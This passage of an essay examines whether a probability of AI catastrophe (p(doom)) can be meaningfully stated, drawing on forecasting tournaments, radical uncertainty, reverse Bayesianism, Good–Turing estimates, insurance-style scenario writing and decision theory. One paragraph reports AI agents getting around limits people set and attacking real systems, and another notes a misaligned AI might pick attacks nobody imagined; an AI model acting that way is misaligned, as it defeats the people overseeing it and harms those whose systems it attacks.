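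Hickman also values numbers because they show what people disagree about. She imagines an optimist who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. The optimist gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist already expects such an attack and would go up only to 10.2%. The two now have something observable to argue about. However, the optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterward, is one in 100,000, ten times the optimist's original estimate of the total risk. This partly supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught the mistake if she had used words like "very unlikely". But it also shows how little feel even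 a professional has for probabilities this small, and even consistent numbers could all be a thousand times too high.

Finally, she argues that short-term questions about AI show who understands the technology better, so we should give less weight to people who are repeatedly surprised by its progress. This is reasonable for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about forecasts of AI milestones. For extinction, the tournament's results so far show no link between accuracy on short-term questions and any particular view of the long-run risk. Its next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

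In 2025 and 2026, AI agents got around limits that people had set for them and in some cases attacked real computer systems. These incidents begin to form a reference class for similar incidents. Someone could estimate how often they happen by consistently counting both the incidents and the occasions on which agents had the opportunity and did nothing wrong. Somewhat larger harms may eventually form a reference class too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such events occur several times, people will be able to check forecasts about them against what happened.

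Extinction is different, for the reason titotal gives about deaths caused by AI. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and a trend would describe current systems, while the worry is about much more capable ones. Developers also change their systems after an incident, so the next incident doesn't come from the same process. A count of contained incidents might mislead in either direction, because the incidents could be early signs of a loss of control or warnings that lead people to prevent it.

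An incident can be evidence about extinction even if it doesn't belong to a reference class for it. Suppose skeptics and worried experts agreed that an incident was three times as likely in a world where AI ends in catastrophe as in a world where it doesn't. By the rules of probability, each should triple their odds of catastrophe. A skeptic at 0.1% would move to 0.3%, and a worried expert at 25% would move to 50%, but their odds would still differ by a factor of about 333. Evidence strong enough to bring the skeptic up to 25% would take the worried expert past 99%. Nobody can establish that the factor for any actual incident is three, when it could as easily be 1.1 or 20.

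## Can a probability cover outcomes nobody has thought of?

John Kay and Mervyn King's argument about radical uncertainty would apply even if someone had good evidence about every known route to an AI catastrophe, because a probability calculated from that evidence would leave out the routes nobody has thought of.

The probabilities someone gives to the possible outcomes have to add up to 1, as when she gives each face of a die 1/6. If she leaves a possible outcome off her list, its share goes to the others. New evidence doesn't correct this, since Bayesian updating only moves probability among the outcomes already on the list. When evidence rules one of them out, its probability is spread over the rest in proportion to what they already had, and an outcome that started at zero stays at zero.

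Kay and King argue that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of large social and technical changes, because these depend on inventions and institutions that people have yet to conceive. They think the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years is "I don't know". As one example of what goes wrong, they cite David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who said in August 2007 that the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If the bank's models had been right, nobody should have expected even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, but the models' probabilities did not account for the possibility that the models were wrong.

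Another of their examples fits the argument less well. Before the 2011 raid on the house in Abbottabad, Barack Obama's advisers gave estimates from about 30% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was inside. Kay and King praise Obama for deciding without combining these figures. But bin Laden was either in the house or not, so the list of outcomes was complete. The example instead suggests that a leader can decide well without settling on a probability.

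### Three percent for someone else

Kay and King dismissed Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments because the questions are so well defined that they leave no room for a complete surprise. The science writer Tom Chivers, reviewing their book for UnHerd, replied that a forecaster can add an item to the list of outcomes for everything that is not on it. He cited the tournament forecasters' probabilities for Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, which were 31% for Luis Arce, 27% for Jeanine Áñez, 23% for Carlos Mesa, 16% for Luis Camacho and 3% for "Someone else or another outcome". The last item is a catch-all, which covers outcomes nobody has thought of or bothered to name.

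Chivers is right that a catch-all completes the list. He accepts that 3% may have been too small and calls that an empirical question, which it is for elections. A forecaster could look up how often the eventual winner was not among the four leading candidates a few months before the vote. Arce's win alone is almost no evidence about whether 3% was the right size, but the results of a few hundred elections would be good evidence. The unnamed winner would also be fairly familiar, a Bolivian politician who takes office and governs. A catch-all for the effects of advanced AI has no comparable record, and nobody knows what would follow if it came true.

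Chivers wondered whether Kay and King were writing for people in finance who would have given the four Bolivian candidates probabilities adding up to exactly 100%. Advice to reserve some probability for other outcomes is useful to those readers, but anyone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe also needs to know how much to reserve.

### Making room for a discovery

Economists have worked out how a consistent person's probabilities should change when she discovers an outcome she had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule that the probabilities of the old outcomes all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose she has 60% on one outcome and 40% on another, and then learns that a third is possible. If she gives the third 10%, the first two each shrink by a tenth, to 54% and 36%, so the first is still one and a half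 times as likely as the second. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating runs the other way. If she later learned that the third outcome was impossible, she would go back to 60% and 40%.

The rule follows from Karni and Vierø's assumption that a discovery doesn't change her preference between two options that differ only in what they pay on the old outcomes. At 60% and 40%, a ticket paying $2 on the first outcome and a ticket paying $3 on the second are both worth $1.20 to her. After the discovery, at 54% and 36%, both are worth $1.08, so she is still indifferent between them. If the ratio of the two probabilities had changed, she would now prefer one of the tickets, which the assumption rules out.

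The assumption is reasonable when someone learns only that something is possible, but people often learn more than that. A doctor might think a patient has either flu or food poisoning until a colleague mentions a parasite she has never heard of. If the colleague adds that the flu season ended early, the probability of flu should fall by a larger proportion than that of food poisoning. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends the rule to such cases by combining it with ordinary Bayesian updating.

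The theory doesn't predict the 10%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that Bayesian theory is no better off, since it gives a rule for revising a prior probability but not for choosing one. In both theories, the missing number has to come from the person's own choices. The comparison is fair, but in this version of the theory the person treats her list as complete until the moment of discovery, so she assigns no probability to outcomes missing from it. This version therefore can't be used to work out today how much of her p(doom) should come from unimagined routes.

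Karni and Vierø's later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), adds the reserve to the theory by including "none of the above" in the list of consequences. With two possible actions and two known consequences, there are four ways things could turn out, because each action could lead to either consequence. Adding "none of the above" raises the number to nine, and the person can only partly describe the five new ones. She can still bet that something off the list will happen, because others can settle the bet afterward even if nobody knew in advance what it would be. Her willingness to bet shows the size of her reserve.

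The theory also allows the reserve to shrink or grow after a discovery. Each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to discover, while relativity and the structure of DNA showed scientists that they knew less than they had supposed. Suppose a person holds 54% and 36% on the named outcomes and 10% in reserve, and then discovers an outcome to which she gives 4%. She might take all of it from the reserve, leaving 54%, 36%, 4% and 6%. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes this approach, treating each discovery as a part split off from an event that stands for whatever people do not yet understand. Or she might take the surprise as a reason to keep 10% in reserve, which gives 51.6%, 34.4%, 4% and 10%. The ratio of the first two is 3 to 2 either way. Her choice depends only on how much she believes remains undiscovered.

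### Counting the kinds seen once

Sometimes data can be used to estimate the probability of a catch-all. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies of 20 species, seven of which she has caught only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next butterfly will belong to a new species is 7/100. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime codebreaking colleague.

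The method works if any of the 100 butterflies could equally well have been the last she caught. The last one would have been new to her only if no other butterfly in the collection belonged to its species, and that is true of seven of the 100. She has to keep sampling in the same place and in the same way for the assumption to hold, so the 7% is no guide if she catches the 101st on another continent.

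Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gives a more general formula for people who cannot name what they might find but can ask whether the next thing will be new. Schipper assumes that the order of discoveries doesn't matter, that the chance of novelty depends only on the number of observations T and the number of different kinds k seen so far, and that the chance of seeing a known kind again depends only on T and on how often it has turned up. The chance that the next observation is new must then be

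(αk + θ) / (T + θ).

Here θ is larger for someone who expected more novelty from the start, and α measures how much the novelty she has already seen leads her to expect more. For the naturalist, T is 100 and k is 20. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, under which the chance of a new species is 1/101, or about 1%. If α is 0.5 instead, the same butterflies give a chance of 11/101, or about 11%.

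Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from a person's choices, so they describe that person's beliefs. He recommends this subjective reading partly because recorded history is short and provides little data on human creativity. He has existential risk in mind, and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of humanity drawing inventions from an urn without knowing what is in it. The formula applies to that urn only if each draw resembles the ones before. That condition arguably fails when a laboratory trains a system unlike any earlier one.

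Someone could apply the Good–Turing estimate to the record of AI incidents. If 30 of 200 incidents were the only ones of their type, the estimated chance that the next one is of a new type would be 15%. But the result depends on how finely the record divides incidents into types. The estimate falls toward zero if the types are few and broad, and rises to 100% if they are so detailed that every incident is unique. Biologists have reasons for how they divide butterflies into species, but nobody has a comparable scheme for AI incidents. Even a good estimate would give only the chance of a new type of incident, and most new types would be nowhere near catastrophic.

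### Scenario writers and insurance underwriters

In *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a group led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposes to shrink the catch-all by imagining more of the outcomes in it. They start from Kay and King's position, regarding AI as a case of radical and not just Knightian uncertainty. They also warn of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

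They sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has observed or imagined. Events move only toward the observed group. Every possible catastrophe would eventually happen and so be observed, and "dark speculation" is meant to identify some of them sooner and with less harm.

In each round of the process, an agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate community of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how large the losses would be. The agency combines these estimates with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another story. In one story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through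 New York subway cars, and 5,000 people then ride in them.

The precedent is American terrorism insurance, in which a federal program requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of cesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, and the wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometers. Insurers have to estimate losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation, although nothing like this has ever happened.

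This is a good precedent for estimating losses. An insurer knows which buildings it covers near that corner and can work out the damage without having seen such an attack. But the request that Carpenter and colleagues reproduce covers only losses, and their proposal also needs probabilities. The probability of a bomb of exactly that size, at that corner and minute, is practically zero. An underwriter would therefore have to estimate the probability of a broader class of attacks, and choosing that class is the reference class problem again.

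Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is meant to prevent panic. A writer may produce a vivid story about the end of the world, and an underwriter who didn't write it can judge it skeptically and give it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues show that this separation improves the estimates if the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined calamity gets larger. For extinction, that assumption may well be backward, since underwriters have plenty of experience with fires and storms but none with the death of everyone. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are themselves too anxious. Speculation could then lead a regulator to ban a technology without good reason, a mistake that an analyst who had never speculated might have avoided.

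Their mathematical model compares an analyst who uses the process with one who doesn't. Catastrophes of each type arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λξ. An attack that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. The analyst who does not speculate notices each imagined risk only with some probability π, and so misjudges its expected loss by

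(π − 1)λξ.

If π is one quarter, she expects this attack to cause losses of $50 million a year, which is $150 million too low. She also underestimates how widely losses could vary. The advantage of speculating is greatest in the early rounds, because the other analyst may gradually hear about the same dangers.

The result is less informative than it looks, because the model measures her error against the speculators' estimate. Carpenter and colleagues let the underwriters misjudge the size of losses, but assume that these mistakes average out to zero. Adding estimates that are right on average will improve a total that leaves them out. The model can't show whether underwriters' probabilities for unprecedented events are right on average.

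The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, that the expected loss is finite, and that nobody forgets a scenario once it is written down. Carpenter and colleagues note that in reality one attack may prompt others, and damage to the power grid may spread to financial markets. A misaligned AI might also deliberately choose a form of attack that nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. The model leaves out harm that builds up slowly.

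The comparison leaves out events known to God alone, because neither analyst can see them. The final estimate covers only observed and imagined events, and the catch-all still has no assigned probability. The catch-all matters again when the agency decides whether to pay for another round, because the value of that round depends on what the agency expects from catastrophes nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues assume that these expectations are stable, but say the assumption could easily fail. They also note that people who have speculated for a long time may become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

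*Dark Speculation* therefore starts from radical uncertainty and ends with probabilities. It can do both because once someone has described an event, the uncertainty about it is no longer radical. The uncertainty is still Knightian, though, and the underwriters have to estimate the event's probability with little more evidence than the forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments had. The stories may be worth writing even if the estimates are poor. A reader of the subway story can see that the plot might fail if the AI company reported the terrorist's questions, or if the police watched the laboratories, and can act on that without knowing how likely the attack is.

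### DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgment

Carpenter and colleagues think that people can reduce their ignorance of unimagined outcomes enough to make useful estimates. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that, for the very long run, they can't. He was writing for impartial altruists, people who want the best total consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

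1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that an idealized version of herself, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason, and no reason to call the actions equally good either.
3. Her understanding is that coarse, because she has not thought of many of the consequences and can describe the others only vaguely.

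He concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other, but that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still do.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is work to reduce the risk from AI. Safety research might make an AI takeover less likely, or it might make companies complacent and speed up development. Even if it works, its total value depends on what humans, or whatever replaces them, do over millions of years. He thinks people can assign such work only a range of expected values, from negative to positive, and he sees no principled way to pick one value within it.

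DiGiovanni rejects the most natural reply, that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out because nobody knows which are larger. In DiGiovanni's view, not knowing which are larger doesn't show that they are equal. When people discover a consequence they had overlooked, they also learn something about what else they may have overlooked, and that would upset any exact balance. This seems right as a point about evidence. A person can still decide to treat the unknowns as balanced, but she is then making an assumption, as is the person who says "one half" about the urn.

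Others object that the argument would also rule out everyday decisions, which have unforeseen consequences too. DiGiovanni replies that people should suspend judgment when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, and that everyday decisions mostly don't depend on such choices. People understand the relevant mechanisms better in everyday decisions and have a record of success with them. The difference is real but gradual, and it is hard to say exactly when people should start suspending judgment.

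In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won with an argument that some preferences survive even if DiGiovanni is right about ranges. Suppose two probability distributions are both reasonable. Action A has an expected value of 10 under the first and 0 under the second, action B has 0 and 10, and action C has 4 under both. C is not the best action under either distribution. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both, which is good reason to prefer it to C. Thornley suggests ruling out actions like C and choosing one that is best under at least one reasonable distribution. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument neat but the support thin, because an action that is best under one distribution may be terrible under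 another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to abandoning a preference that holds under every reasonable probability distribution but one, and proposed that preferences come in degrees. Clifton doubted that anyone could say where the set of reasonable distributions ends, which would leave the degrees unclear as well. Toby Crisford, whose *A case for ignoring unawareness* made the shortlist, gave practical reasons for setting the problem aside. DiGiovanni replied that ignoring unawareness doesn't settle what to do next. One person might ignore it by giving to malaria charities, and another by trying to take account of every strange long-run possibility.

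The judges said their minds had not changed significantly, and they withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence that the replies fail.

His argument is about whether actions are good overall, so someone could accept it and still state a p(doom). She might put extinction at 5% and have no idea whether preventing it would make the universe better in the end. But his point about cancellation also applies to probabilities. A forecaster who ignores unimagined routes to catastrophe because she assumes unimagined safeguards will offset them has no evidence for that assumption.

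### Extinction without a list of causes

The problem looks less severe for a question like "Will humanity die out by 2100?", since yes and no cover every possibility. Sometimes a forecaster can estimate the probability without listing any causes, as Chivers does for financial crises. He counts about two global crises in the past century and starts from a 20% chance per decade. That count includes crises whose causes nobody had foreseen. Similarly, an actuary in 1900 could estimate how many 60-year-olds would die that year even if he was badly wrong about the causes of death.

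A rough figure of this kind exists for natural extinction. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 every year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower. Some philosophers would object that only survivors can do this calculation. The figure covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural hazards nobody has identified, but not AI, which has existed for almost none of that time.

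Without a count, forecasters usually add up the routes they can name, and Kay and King's objection applies to that method. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to AI systems that escape human control, 1% to pathogens designed with AI and 0.5% to a war that AI sets off, and treats these as mutually exclusive, for a total of 3.5%. If the three estimates are sound, the true total is at least 3.5%, because other routes can only add to it, but the calculation sets no upper limit. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% doesn't set one either, since it covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power. The three estimates may also be too high, if people later invent safeguards that nobody has imagined.

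Karni and Vierø distinguish discoveries that add to the list of outcomes from discoveries that divide an old outcome more finely. A new route to extinction divides "humanity dies out" more finely. Someone who already held a total of 5% for extinction does not have to raise it just because she learns of another route. The forecaster who reached 3.5% by adding up the routes she knew does have to raise hers, unless she had set aside some probability for unknown ones. A person can therefore have a consistent credence in extinction while being unaware of most of its possible causes, but she lacks a good reason to choose 5% over 1% or 20%.

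P(doom) usually covers both extinction and "comparable" catastrophes, but nobody can judge whether an outcome is comparable to extinction until someone has described it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by setting a measurable threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. But a threshold based on deaths leaves out catastrophes that kill few people, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future, which some people who quote a p(doom) mean to include.

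## Does a person who refuses to state a number have one anyway?

Someone who sees no good reason to put the chance of extinction at 5% instead of 1% or 20% still has to decide whether to work for an AI company, vote for limits on it or pay into a pension. Bayesians reply that such decisions reveal the probability she won't state. If she pays into the pension, she must think it likely enough that she will live to draw it, and an observer could work out how likely by changing the terms until she stopped paying. On this view, she has a p(doom) even if she refuses to state it.

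### Reading a credence from a choice

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure beliefs in this way in "Truth and Probability", a talk from 1926. He imagined a traveler at a crossroads who thinks he knows which road to take but isn't sure, and who sees someone across the fields he could ask. If the wrong road would add 60 minutes to his trip, and his credence that he has the right road is p, then going ahead without asking adds (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average. If he would spend up to 15 minutes going to ask, but no more, then (1 − p) × 60 = 15, so p is 0.75, even if he never states a number or thinks of one.

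Ramsey thought people make bets of this kind all their lives. Whoever goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if she doubted it enough. Her choice also depends on how much she minds the walk and the delay, so Ramsey needed a way to measure how much people value things. He started with an event that a person doesn't care about in itself and is equally willing to bet on or against. Her credence in it must be one half, and he used bets on it to build a scale of values. Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, considers this a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief, and in many ways still the best one.

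The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar theory without knowing of Ramsey's. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* reports that he defined a person's credence in an event as P/S, where P is the price at which she would just as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays S if the event happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a national power grid by 2030. If she names $60, her credence is 0.06. De Finetti required her to name a single price and to either buy or sell at it, which gives her a reason to be honest, because a dishonest price could force her to buy the ticket for more than she thinks it is worth or sell it for less.

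De Finetti also required her prices to be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. She would pay $510 for a ticket worth $1,000 if the blackout happens and another $510 for a ticket worth $1,000 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1,020, gets back $1,000 and loses $20 whatever happens. If both credences were 0.49, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for $980 and collect $1,000. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose prices break the rules of probability. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey those rules.

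This leaves her free to price the blackout ticket at $60 and the opposite ticket at $940, or the two at $600 and $400. De Finetti accepted that. He held that probability exists only in people's minds, and wrote that the reasons behind a probability "do not need to derive from a precise positive criterion".

The argument also doesn't apply to a person who declines to trade, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she can always avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet. Bayesians can answer, using Ramsey's train example, that nobody can refuse all the bets that life offers. But to guarantee her a loss, a bookmaker needs her to take several bets on the same event, in directions he chooses and at prices she has named. Ordinary life rarely forces anyone to do that. For example, people can buy a pension (a bet on survival) or life insurance (a bet on death) without buying the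 other, and the companies set the prices.

### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage did without the bookmaker. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he started from a person's preferences among acts, where an act is anything that leads to a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and to no omelet if it is rotten. Savage assumed that the person can also compare imaginary acts, which attach any outcome to any state, and that her preferences satisfy seven axioms:

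1. Ordering: for any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness), and her preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).
2. The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, what that outcome is makes no difference to her choice between them.
3. Stable tastes: she ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state of the world.
4. Stable likelihoods: which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
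5. Something at stake: she prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. Fine division: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into pieces so small that changing the outcome in any one piece would not reverse her preference.
7. Dominance: if she prefers an act to every outcome that a second act could produce, she does not prefer the second act.

Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a numerical value, or utility, to every outcome, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. The axioms don't mention numerical probabilities, so someone who refuses to state a number can't object that Savage assumed what he set out to prove. If she accepts the axioms as a description of sensible choice, she has to accept the number as well.

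The economist Milton Friedman rejected Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, writing in 1976 that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." John Kay quotes the sentence in *Radical uncertainty*, a 2016 column for the *Financial Times*, and imagines someone asking Churchill who will win the war and hearing "Britain, with probability 0.7". The joke is a little unfair, because Friedman's claim doesn't imply that Churchill would state a number. In an earlier essay, Friedman had argued that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion. The equations may predict his shots very well even if he doesn't know them. Similarly, people may act as if they assigned probabilities without actually having any in mind.

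In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating a credence as a psychological quantity and treated it instead as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximize expected utility. De Finetti wrote in 1931 that he was replacing his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious person who has no trouble grading beliefs. Vicig and Seidenfeld quote this passage in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011) and add that de Finetti and Savage later agreed that no real person would accept all the bets the theory requires.

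### Alexander's case for naming a number

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander gives five arguments for assigning probabilities to one-off events, without using axioms. His examples are a Biden victory in the 2024 election, a landing on Mars before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI this century.

He first argues that words are too coarse. An expert who has studied the rockets might call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but so is a trip to Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. Percentages give her a hundred grades to choose from, and space agencies would act differently on 5% and 25%. He answers the objection that this is false precision by saying that the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% has turned out to carry information. That is a good reply for questions that forecasters have been able to check, but it doesn't answer Demis Hassabis's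 complaint about precision, which concerned a question that nobody can check.

Alexander's second argument is that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. He would give 50% for heads on a fair coin, 50% for a coin with an unknown bias, and 50% for an unknown process whose results someone has sorted into two bins and labeled at random. He thinks this is no odder than answering "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although he has dozens of excellent studies on vaccines and none on monkey blood. He can say how much evidence he has separately, if asked. Someone who claims only that no number is warranted can accept all of this, because it implies that having a number doesn't show that a person has grounds for it.

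Alexander's third argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, their number has properties that 38% would lack. Their forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters would independently arrive at something close, the number changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who used it would make money. Alexander thinks the only objection to calling such a number the chance of the event is metaphysical. He offers the word "shmrobability" to anyone who insists on that objection, and says his shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

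The argument works for impeachment, but the 20% lacks most of the properties that supported the 17%, even if Alexander calls both probabilities. Nobody can test how well calibrated forecasts of extinction are, and no trader can profit from a correct one. Good forecasters also don't arrive independently at similar numbers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration showed.

Fourth, he answers the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander compares mentioning that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns from either remark that someone well-informed has found some arguments convincing, even though the remark isn't itself an argument. This seems right, although the remark about climatologists is stronger evidence because they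 agree with each other.

Finally, Alexander considers the objection that AI is harder to model than rockets or Congress. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about it more lightly. But he says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The 50% depends on how the question divides the possibilities. If it asks whether AI will kill everyone, take control but leave people alive, or do neither, the same ignorance suggests one third for extinction. Alexander is right that people know enough to reject some numbers. He adds that someone who arrives at a specific number after weighing the arguments can state it without claiming to be an expert. A person who refuses to give a number can accept both points and reply that she hasn't arrived at one.

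### Ninety balls in an urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Before someone draws one ball, people choose between the top two bets in this table, then between the bottom two.

| Bet on | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
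| Red | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Vicig and Seidenfeld report that audiences with very different levels of training most often choose red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. A person who goes by probabilities and prefers red to black must think black less likely than red, so her credence in black is below 1/3. If she also prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, she must think black more likely than red, which requires a credence above 1/3, so no single credence in black fits both choices.

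These choices break the sure-thing principle. The top two bets both pay nothing on yellow, and the bottom two both pay $1,000 on it, so yellow should make no difference to either choice. Without the yellow column, the two choices are the same. Most people seem to want a known chance of winning. Red wins with probability 1/3 and black or yellow with probability 2/3, while the chances of the other two bets could lie anywhere in a wide range.

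Savage's followers can say that people are making a mistake, as they do in arithmetic. But Ellsberg reported that some experts in decision theory kept their choices after thinking about the conflict with the axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a more constructive answer. A person who distrusts the bet on black can toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. With b black balls, her chance of winning is half of b/90 plus half of (60 − b)/90, which is 1/3 for every b. So if she may choose between black and yellow, the unknown mixture gives her no practical reason to prefer red. But the 1/3 comes from the coin, and she would still have no opinion about how many of the balls are black.

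Ellsberg's urn shows that Friedman's sentence is false as a general description, because we can't treat people who make the common choices as if they assigned a single probability to black. It doesn't show that those choices are reasonable, or that people who decline to give a p(doom) would choose the same way.

### A gap between the buying price and the selling price

A refuser can keep the sure-thing principle and give up completeness, the assumption that a person always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. The economist Truman Bewley did this in his Knightian decision theory of 1986. He represented a person by a set of probabilities, and she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. He also assumed inertia, which means that she stays with what she already has or plans unless she prefers something else.

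Suppose such a person would pay at most $20 for the blackout ticket and would sell one for no less than $200. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. No bookmaker can use these prices to guarantee that she loses money. Selling the ticket for $200 leaves her in the same position as buying the opposite ticket for $800, so if she buys one of each at the highest prices she would accept, she pays $820 for a certain $1,000. Inertia also protects her, because she makes no trade between options she can't compare. Without it, she might exchange one option for a second that she can't compare with it, and then exchange the second for a slightly worse version of the first. But someone has to decide what counts as the status quo, which for AI could mean continuing to train larger models or keeping the ones that exist.

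De Finetti and Savage thought that a gap like this showed only that the person hadn't finished thinking, or that others hadn't finished questioning her. In a joint 1962 essay, they compared it to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. We can calculate limits for the triangle's area, but it still has one definite area.

The two accounts predict different behavior. Suppose a bet pays $1,000 if the catastrophe happens. A person with a hidden credence of 0.10 would gladly buy it at $95, gladly sell it at $105, and be indifferent at $100. If she has thought hard about it and still won't buy or sell at any of these prices, no single number describes her credence. The test is imperfect because people also refuse to trade when they suspect that the other party knows more, as buyers of used cars do. Bayesians can explain many gaps between buying and selling prices this way.

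An underwriter who names a premium shows only that he thinks the probability of the event is lower than some figure. Keynes made this point in 1921 in answer to the argument that insurance proves every event has a probability, and he noted that different brokers quote different premiums on the same evidence. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, people have since made the same argument by citing the willingness of Lloyd's of London to insure against the capture of the Loch Ness Monster.

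De Finetti and Savage also tried to show that a gap costs money. They imagined 100 tickets priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, each paying €100 if an event happens. Another 100 tickets at the same prices pay €100 each if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it, for €2,719. She gains €3,581 if the event happens and €981 if it doesn't. Someone with a gap from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only the 53 cheapest tickets on the event and the 27 cheapest against it, and gains €90 less in either case.

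Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this is true only if the person with the gap judges each ticket by itself. If she compares whole bundles, she will reject the 53 and 27 because other bundles leave her better off whatever happens. The remaining bundles are exactly those that some single credence would recommend. She could, for example, buy the 50 cheapest tickets of each kind for a certain profit of €2,450, as someone with a credence of 0.5 would. An observer could correctly describe her purchase with a credence of 0.5, but she might have bought the bundle because it required no opinion about the event.

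### Small worlds and Norway in the year 3000

Savage limited his theory to "small worlds", simplified problems in which a person can list the states and outcomes that matter, such as whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet. He wrote that the advice to look before you leap, taken to its logical extreme, would require a person to choose one plan for her whole life in view of every possible state of the world. He called this utterly ridiculous, and thought that people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In a 1972 footnote, he called it tempting to represent an unsure person by a set of probabilities instead of one.

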